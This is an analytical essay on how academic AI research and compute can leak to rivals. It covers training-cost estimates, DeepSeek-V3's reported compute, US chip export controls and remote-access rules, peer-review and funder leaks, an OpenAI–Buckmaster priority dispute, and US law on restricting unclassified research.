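### Chip-hours and ideas

If a research group lends a visitor 1,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), it has 1,000 fewer for its own experiments, but it can explain its method to any number of visitors and still know it. The owner of a cluster can also refuse a user, count the hours each person uses and close an account overnight, which nobody can do with an idea that someone has already learned.

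Control over who uses computing power depends mostly on keeping ownership of the machines. A company that rents out chips can monitor a customer's account and close it, but it has little say over who uses a chip after selling it. Even when a company closes an account, the user keeps any model they have already trained and copied elsewhere.

### The cost of a training run

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple rule:

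operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 58,000 chip-hours, or roughly $120,000 at $2 an hour. That speed is a little high. The H800, a common Nvidia training chip, can do nearly 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that developers get 15 to 35 percent of the maximum speed during pretraining and pay $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those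 assumptions, the same run costs about $100,000 to $470,000.

The number of chips determines how long the run takes. At the faster speed, a group with eight chips would need about ten months. The university group's method would cut this to eight months and save about $23,000, but it wouldn't change what a group that size can attempt.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 operations, about 6,000 times as many as in the example. At the example's speed and price, the run would take about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million. An academic cluster with 64 chips would need more than 600 years. Larger runs have probably taken place since, but companies seldom disclose the compute behind their newest models.

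Other methods give lower costs, but of the same order of magnitude. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, counting energy and wear on the hardware instead of the cost of renting it. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which on that estimate would be about $400 million.

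The method would save 20 percent of the cost of a $700 million run, or $140 million. Lack of compute limits the use of post-training methods much less, because anyone can start from downloaded weights. For example, the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost a small fraction of what it cost to train the base model.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives an unusually complete account of the compute used to train the model. Its cost estimates assume a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

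| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The company used 2,048 H800 chips and finished pretraining in under two months. With 37 billion weights active for each of 14.8 trillion tokens, training takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the rule above. Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, which is fast but believable.

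Many people took the $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek warned that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Those experiments include ablations, in which developers remove or change one part of a system to see whether it matters. The figure also excludes salaries. Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of the development costs of leading models.

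According to Denain and Wu, final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and for 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over similar periods. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, a $5.6 million final run implies about $25 million to $58 million of research compute in total, including experiments. This is only a rough estimate, since the percentages cover a year's work on several models.

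The missing experiments matter here because they are the part of compute spending that published research can reduce. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers would therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent when its Hailuo video models are excluded, although that calculation understates the share. The data cover three companies and have wide margins of error, so the idea remains plausible but unproven.

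### Computing time as a leak

Academic computing power can also leak, usually through an account opened for a legitimate reason. On a typical university cluster, staff and students apply for accounts, and a professor can sponsor one for a visitor or an outside collaborator, who may log in from anywhere. The scheduling software records who ran each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran, but not its purpose. This makes it hard to distinguish a visitor who trains models for a company back home from any other heavy user.

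The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on government computers and on cloud services that companies contribute. A researcher at a US institution has to lead the project, and reviewers assess the proposal before granting any time. These initial checks focus on the leader and the plan. After that, NAIRR relies largely on the leader to know what each team member is running.

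Cloud companies also give research groups credits for renting chips. The company can see which account is using the credits, but several people may share that account. Programs often log in with a key, a long password that a student can easily leave in published code. Anyone who finds the key can spend the credits until somebody notices the bill.

The amount of computing power taken is usually small. A visitor who misuses 5,000 chip-hours has taken about $10,000 worth, less than a tenth of the cost of the 7-billion-parameter run and about 0.2 percent of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's. A foreign company could rent those hours more easily than it could recruit the visitor. The greater danger is probably that the same login gives access to the group's code, filtered data and run records, since clusters generally keep these on shared storage.

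American export rules barely cover this kind of access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud isn't subject to its regulations. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley. BIS also held that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they can't download it and don't receive code or controlled technology.

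On that reading, a collaborator in Shanghai who runs ordinary jobs on a cluster in Ohio generally needs no export licence, though sanctions or the terms of a grant may still forbid the access. Deemed-export rules don't restrict campus visitors' use of the chips either, because those rules cover the release of controlled technology, and computing time isn't technology.

The university therefore has to rely mostly on its own rules. It can give each person a separate account with a limit on hours, block visitors from project files, and close a visitor's account on the day the visit ends. These steps take little effort, and the most common lapse is probably forgetting to close the account.

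### Chip sales to China

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

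The change opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200 to China, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Reluctance at the top of the agency doesn't seem to be the reason, since Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

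Meanwhile, BIS was closing a gap in the rules on which companies count as Chinese. In May it confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). "D:5" is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Chinese companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned.

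### Renting chips from abroad

BIS restricted the renting of computing power on November 19, 2026, with a rule that took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), exporters now need a licence to export advanced chips to any destination if they know the chips will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Data centres that were already providing such compute have 90 days to obtain a licence.

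The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered these countries unusually likely to pass chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). While tightening control over chips, the rule formally removed most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including an export classification for model weights that BIS had said it wouldn't enforce.

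"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H800 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H800s. A cluster just under the limit could train the 7-billion-parameter model in about three days. It could repeat DeepSeek-V3's full reported training run in about five months, if the chips worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to split a large run between sites. A company could probably still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments.

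Data centres in the United States are a larger gap. Chinese companies can legally build them there and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. This is legal because a chip that stays in the country hasn't been exported. University clusters fall outside the new rule for the same reason. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to remote use. According to Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, the bill had passed the House by mid-November but wasn't yet law.

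### How well a fence around chips would hold

The argument for controlling compute first is largely practical. A government can count chips, and a cluster big enough for a frontier training run needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. Ideas can't be counted and are easier to hide. Chip controls also don't depend on keeping papers secret.

Published efficiency gains can help companies do more with each chip. DeepSeek is the usual example. It used Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that hid most of the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating, and described the technique in its report. At the historical pace of such gains, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current performance in a little over two years.

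The leader can also read published papers and adopt the same efficiency gains. If both sides use a better method, the one with ten times the compute still has an advantage, and by the time the follower reaches a given level of ability, the leader has moved past it. Efficiency gains are therefore a serious objection to restricting China's access to computing power if the purpose is to keep a given ability out of China permanently, but they matter much less if the purpose is to preserve a lead.

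Smuggling is a more direct problem. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be equivalent to about a million H100s. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, which are closely related to the H100.

The public evidence for that estimate is suggestive, though weaker than SemiAnalysis makes out. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of this gap exists because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sent them, so a server that travels legally through Malaysia would also widen it. The category also includes ordinary servers. Price is better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to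 $450,000 each, far more than most ordinary servers cost. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, and think re-exports from the United States are larger still. They rely partly on private sources and sell the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the total.

Chinese chips have so far done less to ease the limits on access to computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on its own Ascend chips. The site has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The comparison covers two sites, not two countries, but it suggests that Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia at the largest scale.

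Seven percent is still a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site in late 2025 could do more than 20 such runs a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that number by the end of 2026. On that forecast, a site with 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity could do about three a month.

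Chip controls probably slow Chinese companies that want to train the largest models, although smuggling on the scale SemiAnalysis describes would remove much of that effect. The controls are poorly suited to keeping a rival from testing an academic result. A company in Shenzhen could test the university group's method on a 7-billion-parameter model for around $120,000, using chips it already owns or can rent in amounts below the new limit. The controls can affect whether that company goes on to use the method in a run thousands of times larger, even if the group publishes its paper.

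## Early access to results before publication

Once a university group publishes a method, a company in Shenzhen can start testing it on the same day as everyone else. Anyone who learns of the method earlier gets a head start. The value of that head start depends on what a rival can do with the method in the months before the paper comes out.

### From proposal to publication

Suppose the group found its 20 percent saving in January and plans to submit a paper in May to NeurIPS, which normally announces decisions in September and meets in December. Many outsiders will see parts of the work before it is published.

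| Stage | Who sees it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Grant proposal | The funder's staff, outside reviewers, the university's grants office | The plan and any early results |
| Experiments | Group members, cluster administrators, companies that supply cloud services and AI tools | Code, logs and prompts |
| Group meetings | Members, visitors, partners from other laboratories | The latest numbers, and what failed |
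| Shared repository | Anyone with a working login, often including former members | The code and its history |
| Submission and peer review | Conference organisers, usually three or more reviewers, anyone a reviewer asks for help | The full paper, often with code |
| Preprint | Everyone | The paper, before or during review |
| Publication | Everyone | The final version |

People who see the work early usually see a rough version. A grant reviewer may learn only that the group hopes to save compute by changing the training procedure, while a conference reviewer sees the whole method and the evidence that it works.

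Many AI researchers post a public version of their paper, called a preprint, at about the time they submit it. Conference reviewers get no early access if the group posts its preprint in May, but up to four months if it waits until September. ICLR, another leading AI conference, makes submissions public during review.

### Peer review and journals

Some peer reviewers break their promise of confidentiality. JASON found that violations of common peer-review practice appeared to happen regularly, which worried the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Both NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had acted against people who broke the confidentiality of proposal reviews. In JASON's view, a reviewer who passes on an idea out of loyalty, under pressure or for a reward commits intentional theft.

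Nobody knows how often reviewers pass on ideas from the submissions they read. A reviewer who suggests such an idea to a former student leaves no record, and the student may not know where it came from. The confirmed cases involve grant proposals, many of them in medicine, so they are weak evidence about AI conferences.

AI tools have added another way for results to leak. A reviewer who pastes a confidential submission into a chatbot gives a copy to the company that runs it. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that, by one company's estimate, AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. Little can have leaked there, because the submissions were already public.

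JASON also mentioned reports of journals that solicit articles, especially from early-career researchers, mainly to harvest the content and share it before publication, but it gave no figures. This probably works less well in AI than in other fields, since AI researchers care more about a few well-known conferences than journals and often post their papers anyway.

### Scholarship reports and favours to colleagues

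Some foreign students have to report on their work to whoever pays for their scholarship. In one of JASON's examples, a student tells a former mentor at home about work in the American laboratory in an obligatory report. The mentor, who had no part in the research, may learn the results before the student's colleagues have checked them. Such a report can also count as public disclosure and spoil a later patent application.

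Reporting duties are ordinary, and some American fellowships also require an annual report. They become a problem when the head of the laboratory doesn't know about them or the student can't safely refuse. A sponsor can threaten to stop funding a student who doesn't gather the information it requests. JASON wanted students to disclose the duty so that the head of the laboratory could decide what goes into the report. Disclosure would work well for an honest student with a routine form to fill in, but much less well for one under pressure from a security service.

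The collegial sharing that JASON described is hard to distinguish from theft because the same act can be either, depending on who gave permission. A professor who sends their unpublished code to a second laboratory they run abroad may be stealing it, since the university where they did the work owns it and has to agree. A student may describe the group's latest result to a friend without knowing that it was confidential, which JASON called inadvertent theft. Customs about sharing differ between subfields, so a newcomer can't just guess them.

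JASON proposed that each laboratory head openly discuss what members may share. The university group could agree in one meeting that members may talk about the general topic but must wait until the preprint is out to discuss the 20 percent figure or the change that produced it. This rule would make a deliberate leak much easier to distinguish from a careless one, though it wouldn't stop a determined thief.

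### Funders

Funders read proposals and progress reports, and can ask questions while the work is under way. They also influence what researchers work on.

On September 30, 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). MI5 said the institute's main purpose was to fund academic research that improves the spying capability of China's Ministry of State Security, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI and other tech research* (2026). More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects it funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding information inside ordinary messages or objects). It was the first such alert that MI5 had published independently.

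China's embassy in London called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated". It lodged a formal protest and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation between the two countries.

MI5 accepted that many academics had dealt with the institute in good faith. Muncaster (2026) notes in *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* that some may not have known the institute was funding the Chinese project they had joined. MI5 therefore advised institutions to trace the funding behind any collaboration with a Chinese partner.

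British law makes it an offence for people to do something they know, or ought reasonably to know, is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service (Stan, 2026, *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’: China rejects MI5 espionage alert*). Now that MI5 has publicly named the institute in its alert, an academic who keeps working with it will find it hard to plead ignorance.

The evidence that secrets leaked is weaker than the headlines suggest. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company Stealing Research* (2026), which carried a Guardian report, describes grants given in return for access to research and says MI5 believes it has clear evidence of sensitive information reaching Chinese intelligence. But AsiaOne and Muncaster name only broad subjects, not individual projects or results, so outsiders can't tell how much the institute learned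 before publication.

The ministry may have benefited more from the research being done at all than from seeing the results early. If it paid for research on hiding messages, that work might never have happened without its money, and it could use the results even if it first read them in a journal.

### A rumour and a year of prompts

Sometimes a rival may only need to hear that somebody has succeeded. In 2026, OpenAI and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had a public dispute about this possibility.

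Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the equations of fluid flow, with heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. According to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. After about 88 hours, its agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with the speed of a fluid becoming infinite. OpenAI announced the result on September 8 in its own *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

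*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and taken up the same method. He said he asked the company when it sent its first prompt, and it eventually agreed that this was after information about their work had reached it. The pair had also been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pushed to leave Alpöge out as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

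OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public. It said that nobody had looked up their user data, that the two proofs differed significantly, and that it had contacted the pair after finishing to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority. Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof". The company said it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. Live Science reported a firmer denial in September, in which OpenAI said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those two months include the breakthrough, so if OpenAI is right, only earlier drafts could have had any effect.

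The proofs don't settle the matter. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's solution follows a method similar to the pair's, but that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, originally developed the approach. Both sides could have taken it from the literature. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had also solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, by a completely different method.

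OpenAI itself says that a rumour prompted the effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has an unknown flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it. He calculates that the agents' output across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, or $6.5 million. A rumour is valuable, even if it contains no mathematics, when it makes a company confident enough to spend that much.

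Rumours are probably less useful in AI research than in mathematics, because a computer can check a finished proof, while testing a new training method takes expensive runs. Epoch AI told its agents to beat a strong technique, but they found only a small part of the improvement a human team had made. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q*. The project apparently led to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but no competitor released a comparable model in the ten months before o1 appeared. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so the same rumour might be more useful today.

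A more specific rumour is more dangerous. "They have cut training costs" gives a rival almost nothing to try, but "they have cut training costs by changing how the learning rate falls" might narrow the rival's search to a few dozen training runs.

The university group can more easily reduce the risk from its prompts. OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out, as Mills notes. The group still has to trust OpenAI, because outsiders can't easily check what goes into a model.

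The pair continued their research after the dispute. In November Terence Tao described their new computer-checkable proof, which they wrote with heavy help from AI. It shows that the equations can break down even without the outside force that OpenAI's proof relied on.

### Companies that delay publication

Some companies deliberately delay publication to give themselves a head start. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish and contribute to the wider field under the changes.

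OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the technical report, the company left out the model's size, architecture and training method, citing both competition and safety.

A company that delays publishing a discovery can use it in the meantime. During a six-month delay, Google DeepMind might use a better training method in a new Gemini model, so competitors would face the improved model before they could read about the method. A university group has no such model to train, so holding back its paper for six months would give nobody a head start unless the group shared the method privately with a company. Another group might also publish first.

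### The value of a head start

If the compute needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, being m months ahead of the whole field in algorithms is worth

2^(m/8)

times as much compute. For six months this is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Someone with a six-month lead could match a competitor while using only 60 percent as much compute.

By the same formula, the university group's gain of 1.25 equals about 2.6 months.

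The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who gave a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Newer estimates vary more widely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which means a halving every six months. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retested important inventions on small models and searched the literature for others. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, which would mean a halving every 20 months or slower.

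| Compute needed halves every | A six-month lead is worth | A gain of 1.25 equals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 2.3 times the compute | 1.6 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 months | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 14 months | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 20 months | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Much of the disagreement is about scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to the transformer brought far larger efficiency gains in big training runs than in small ones, and that this change accounted for most of the progress they could explain. The faster rates are therefore probably more accurate for a leading company than for a university group that trains small models.

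### One paper and the whole field's lead

The figure of 2.6 months probably overstates the value of the group's discovery. AI conferences accept thousands of papers a year, and many of them report improvements. If just 100 of these each cut compute requirements by 20 percent on top of the others, requirements would fall about five-billion-fold in a year (1.25^100). The field's actual gain is roughly threefold a year, which equals only about five such savings combined (1.25^5).

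Most reported gains must therefore shrink or disappear when someone combines them or applies them to large models. Two papers may fix the same inefficiency, so that using both saves no more than using one. A method may also improve on a badly tuned baseline but save nothing for a company whose system is already well tuned. Someone who steals one unpublished paper should expect a much smaller gain than its abstract reports.

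A laboratory that is six months ahead of the whole field will have more new results next month, while someone who steals a single paper has nothing new once that paper is published.

"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, is the obvious counterexample to the view that individual papers are unimportant. A rival who had read it six months early would have gained much more than a 20 percent saving. But its value became clear only as people trained larger models, so someone who stole it in early 2017 might easily have ignored it. For the same reason, a university would struggle to identify the few papers that deserved special protection.

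### How long an insight lasts

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of how long a secret method stays exclusive. The company released a preview on September 12, 2024, and published test scores but not the method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made copying harder. Eleven weeks later, Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview, which beat the o1 preview on some mathematics tests. DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the full o1, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the preview.

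Some of that speed may have come from distillation, as US officials alleged. But Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Moonshot published a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. The timing suggests that any strong laboratory that knew reasoning models worked could have found the idea.

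OpenAI's head start was longer than the four months, because its researchers had the method before the public saw the model. If the Q* report concerned an early version of this method, they were at least 14 months ahead of R1. Keeping the work secret inside the company seems to have gained more time than withholding the method after release.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These averages combine results on many tests, so the gap on a particular skill can be smaller or larger.

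These lags are only a rough guide to how long an insight stays valuable. A follower may catch up by using more compute, distilling the leader's model or finding a different method, and never discover the original one. The estimates are also measured from public releases, so they leave out the months when a company was using a model only internally.

### Whether the rival would have got it anyway

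*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge a leak by asking whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, which the paper calls counterfactual possession. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from another attacker or read it in someone else's paper.

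OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only smaller versions, for fear of misuse. That August, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy of the full model, partly to show that holding it back was futile. OpenAI released the full version in November. Withholding a result that students can copy within six months delays a well-funded company very little.

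Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the publication policy they would like the whole field to follow, rather than excuse a risky publication because somebody else would soon publish the same thing. If everyone used that excuse, nobody would ever hold anything back. The argument is persuasive when a group is deciding whether to publish at all. It matters less when work leaks shortly before publication, because the group itself will give rivals the same knowledge on a known date.

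They also argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. For the university group's method, a small firm without a cluster falls below the zone, and a leading laboratory may be above it because it has already found something similar. The most worrying rival is a company with many chips and competent engineers but few original researchers. Better AI agents shift both ends of the zone by helping weaker teams use a result and stronger teams discover it themselves.

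A rough value for early access follows from multiplying four numbers:

value = saving × chance it works at scale × chance of a large run before publication × chance the rival wouldn't have found it

If a rival does one $100 million training run a year and learns of the method four months before the preprint, the method could save it $20 million. We guess a one-in-four chance that the saving holds for a large model, a one-in-three chance that the run starts in those four months, and a three-in-four chance that the rival wouldn't have found the method itself. Early access is then worth about $1.25 million, minus the cost of testing the method. A rival that could postpone its run to use the method would gain more, but it could also get the saving without early access by waiting for the paper.

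The guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but the formula still shows that the group can make a leak less valuable by publishing sooner. If it posted the preprint two months after the discovery instead of four, the chance of a run starting in that time would halve, and so would the value of a leak. The group has little control over whether the method works at scale or whether somebody else finds it.

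## What US law lets researchers and agencies withhold

The university group can make a leak less valuable by posting its preprint sooner, but a government might prefer that the group keep its method secret for longer. US law gives agencies few ways to require this for unclassified university research, and most of them work only if the agency writes the restriction into the grant.

The group has far more freedom to withhold. It can delay a paper, keep its failed runs private and never release the messy codebase. Its funder mostly pushes for openness. Once they publish, researchers with NSF awards issued since January 22, 2026 must deposit their papers in a public archive immediately, without the old 12-month delay, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*.

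### The Corson panel and Directive 189

Today's rules come from a debate over whether open science was helping the Soviet military. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson of Cornell University examined the question. According to JASON's *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024), the panel concluded that open scientific communication posed no material near-term military danger compared with the other ways technology got out.

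The panel sorted university research into three categories. The largest by far was research where the benefits of total openness outweighed any near-term military gain to the Soviet Union. Some research clearly needed classification. Limited restrictions short of classification made sense for a small "gray area" between the two.

The panel wanted restrictions in the gray area only if four conditions were all met. The technology had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. It had to have direct military uses, or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. Obtaining it had to give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit. The United States had to be the only source, or the other sources had to be friendly countries that guarded the information equally well. Most academic AI research would not meet the last condition today, because researchers in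 China publish so much of it themselves.

President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, dropped the gray area between unrestricted and classified research. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. Such research stays unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the government has to classify it. Officials reaffirmed the policy in 2001 and 2010, and much of its wording is now in federal procurement rules, as JASON noted in 2019.

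The directive applies only to federally funded research at universities and laboratories. Its definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, so it never covered a company's training recipe. It also makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", so export controls can still apply.

Classification is hard to use. Donovan points out that NSF and the National Institutes of Health have no officials who can classify new information as secret or top secret. They have to refer it to another agency, and people told Donovan that this almost never happens. An NSF official who thought the group's 20 percent saving was dangerous would have to persuade someone at another agency, such as the Pentagon, to classify it.

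### Two exclusions from export controls

The Commerce Department's export rules cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Two exclusions exempt most academic AI from those rules.

One exclusion covers published information. Once the group posts its paper, code or weights where anyone can get them, a company in Shenzhen can download them without an export licence. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that the group sends to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, in any country, with the intention of publishing it. A foreign reviewer can therefore see the whole method months before publication without anyone breaking export law, although the reviewer still owes the group confidentiality.

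The other exclusion, for fundamental research, covers results that the researchers intend to publish, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion lets them discuss unfinished work with foreign students in a meeting or seminar.

JASON calls this protection fragile, because a single contract term can end it. Suppose a chip company offers the group free computing time and asks to check the paper for the company's confidential information before submission. The project keeps its protection, because that kind of review doesn't count as a restriction. It would lose the protection if the group agreed to let the company veto publication, or if a federal sponsor required approval before publishing.

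The exclusion covers only what comes out of the research. If the chip company also lends the group controlled software, the export rules still apply to that software. The exclusion also doesn't cover material the researchers never intend to publish, such as the group's codebase and failed runs. These are the parts of the project with the most left to protect. For now this makes little difference, because the Commerce Department's control list doesn't include ordinary methods of training AI models.

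### How deemed exports work

A group that loses its fundamental research status has to worry about deemed exports. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. Explaining a method aloud can be enough. A university would work through three questions:

1. Is the information subject to the export rules at all? Published information and fundamental research are not.
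2. Is the person foreign in the legal sense? Permanent residents of the United States don't count.
3. Do the rules require a licence to send this technology to the person's country?

The answer to the first question is no for a Chinese doctoral student in the university group, because the group plans to publish. If the group had given a sponsor a veto, the university would have to move to the third question. It probably still wouldn't need a licence, because a cheaper way of training language models isn't on the control list. The answer could easily be different for an advanced chip design or missile guidance software.

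Deemed-export rules are unusual in covering know-how. JASON notes that the legal definition of technology includes skill training and working knowledge, so an experienced engineer can break the law without handing over any files. But the rules apply only to listed technology, and much of the know-how in AI research concerns methods that aren't on any list.

### Controlled unclassified information

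Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires people to protect. In effect, it brought back the gray area between classified and unrestricted information that Directive 189 had left out. President Obama set up the current programme in 2010 to replace a patchwork of agency labels. By 2019 the official register had 125 categories, including one for pesticide producer surveys, but none dealt directly with the conduct of academic research.

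People who hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) must work in a controlled space where nobody unauthorised can overhear them. They need printers that don't retain data, and computers that meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements. The university group would probably have to stop using the shared cluster and keep visitors out of the room.

Donovan quotes JASON's estimate that such security could roughly double the cost of a research programme, adding $1 million to $3 million a year to a budget of about the same size. The estimate draws on the University of Oklahoma's spending, including a $7 million office building secure enough for classified work, so it is probably too high for a group that only needs to protect some files.

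In 2019, JASON advised against using CUI to protect any more kinds of university research. It found many CUI categories confusing, the handling rules unsettled, and both a poor fit with Directive 189. It did not object to existing uses, such as protecting medical and student records, which universities already know how to handle.

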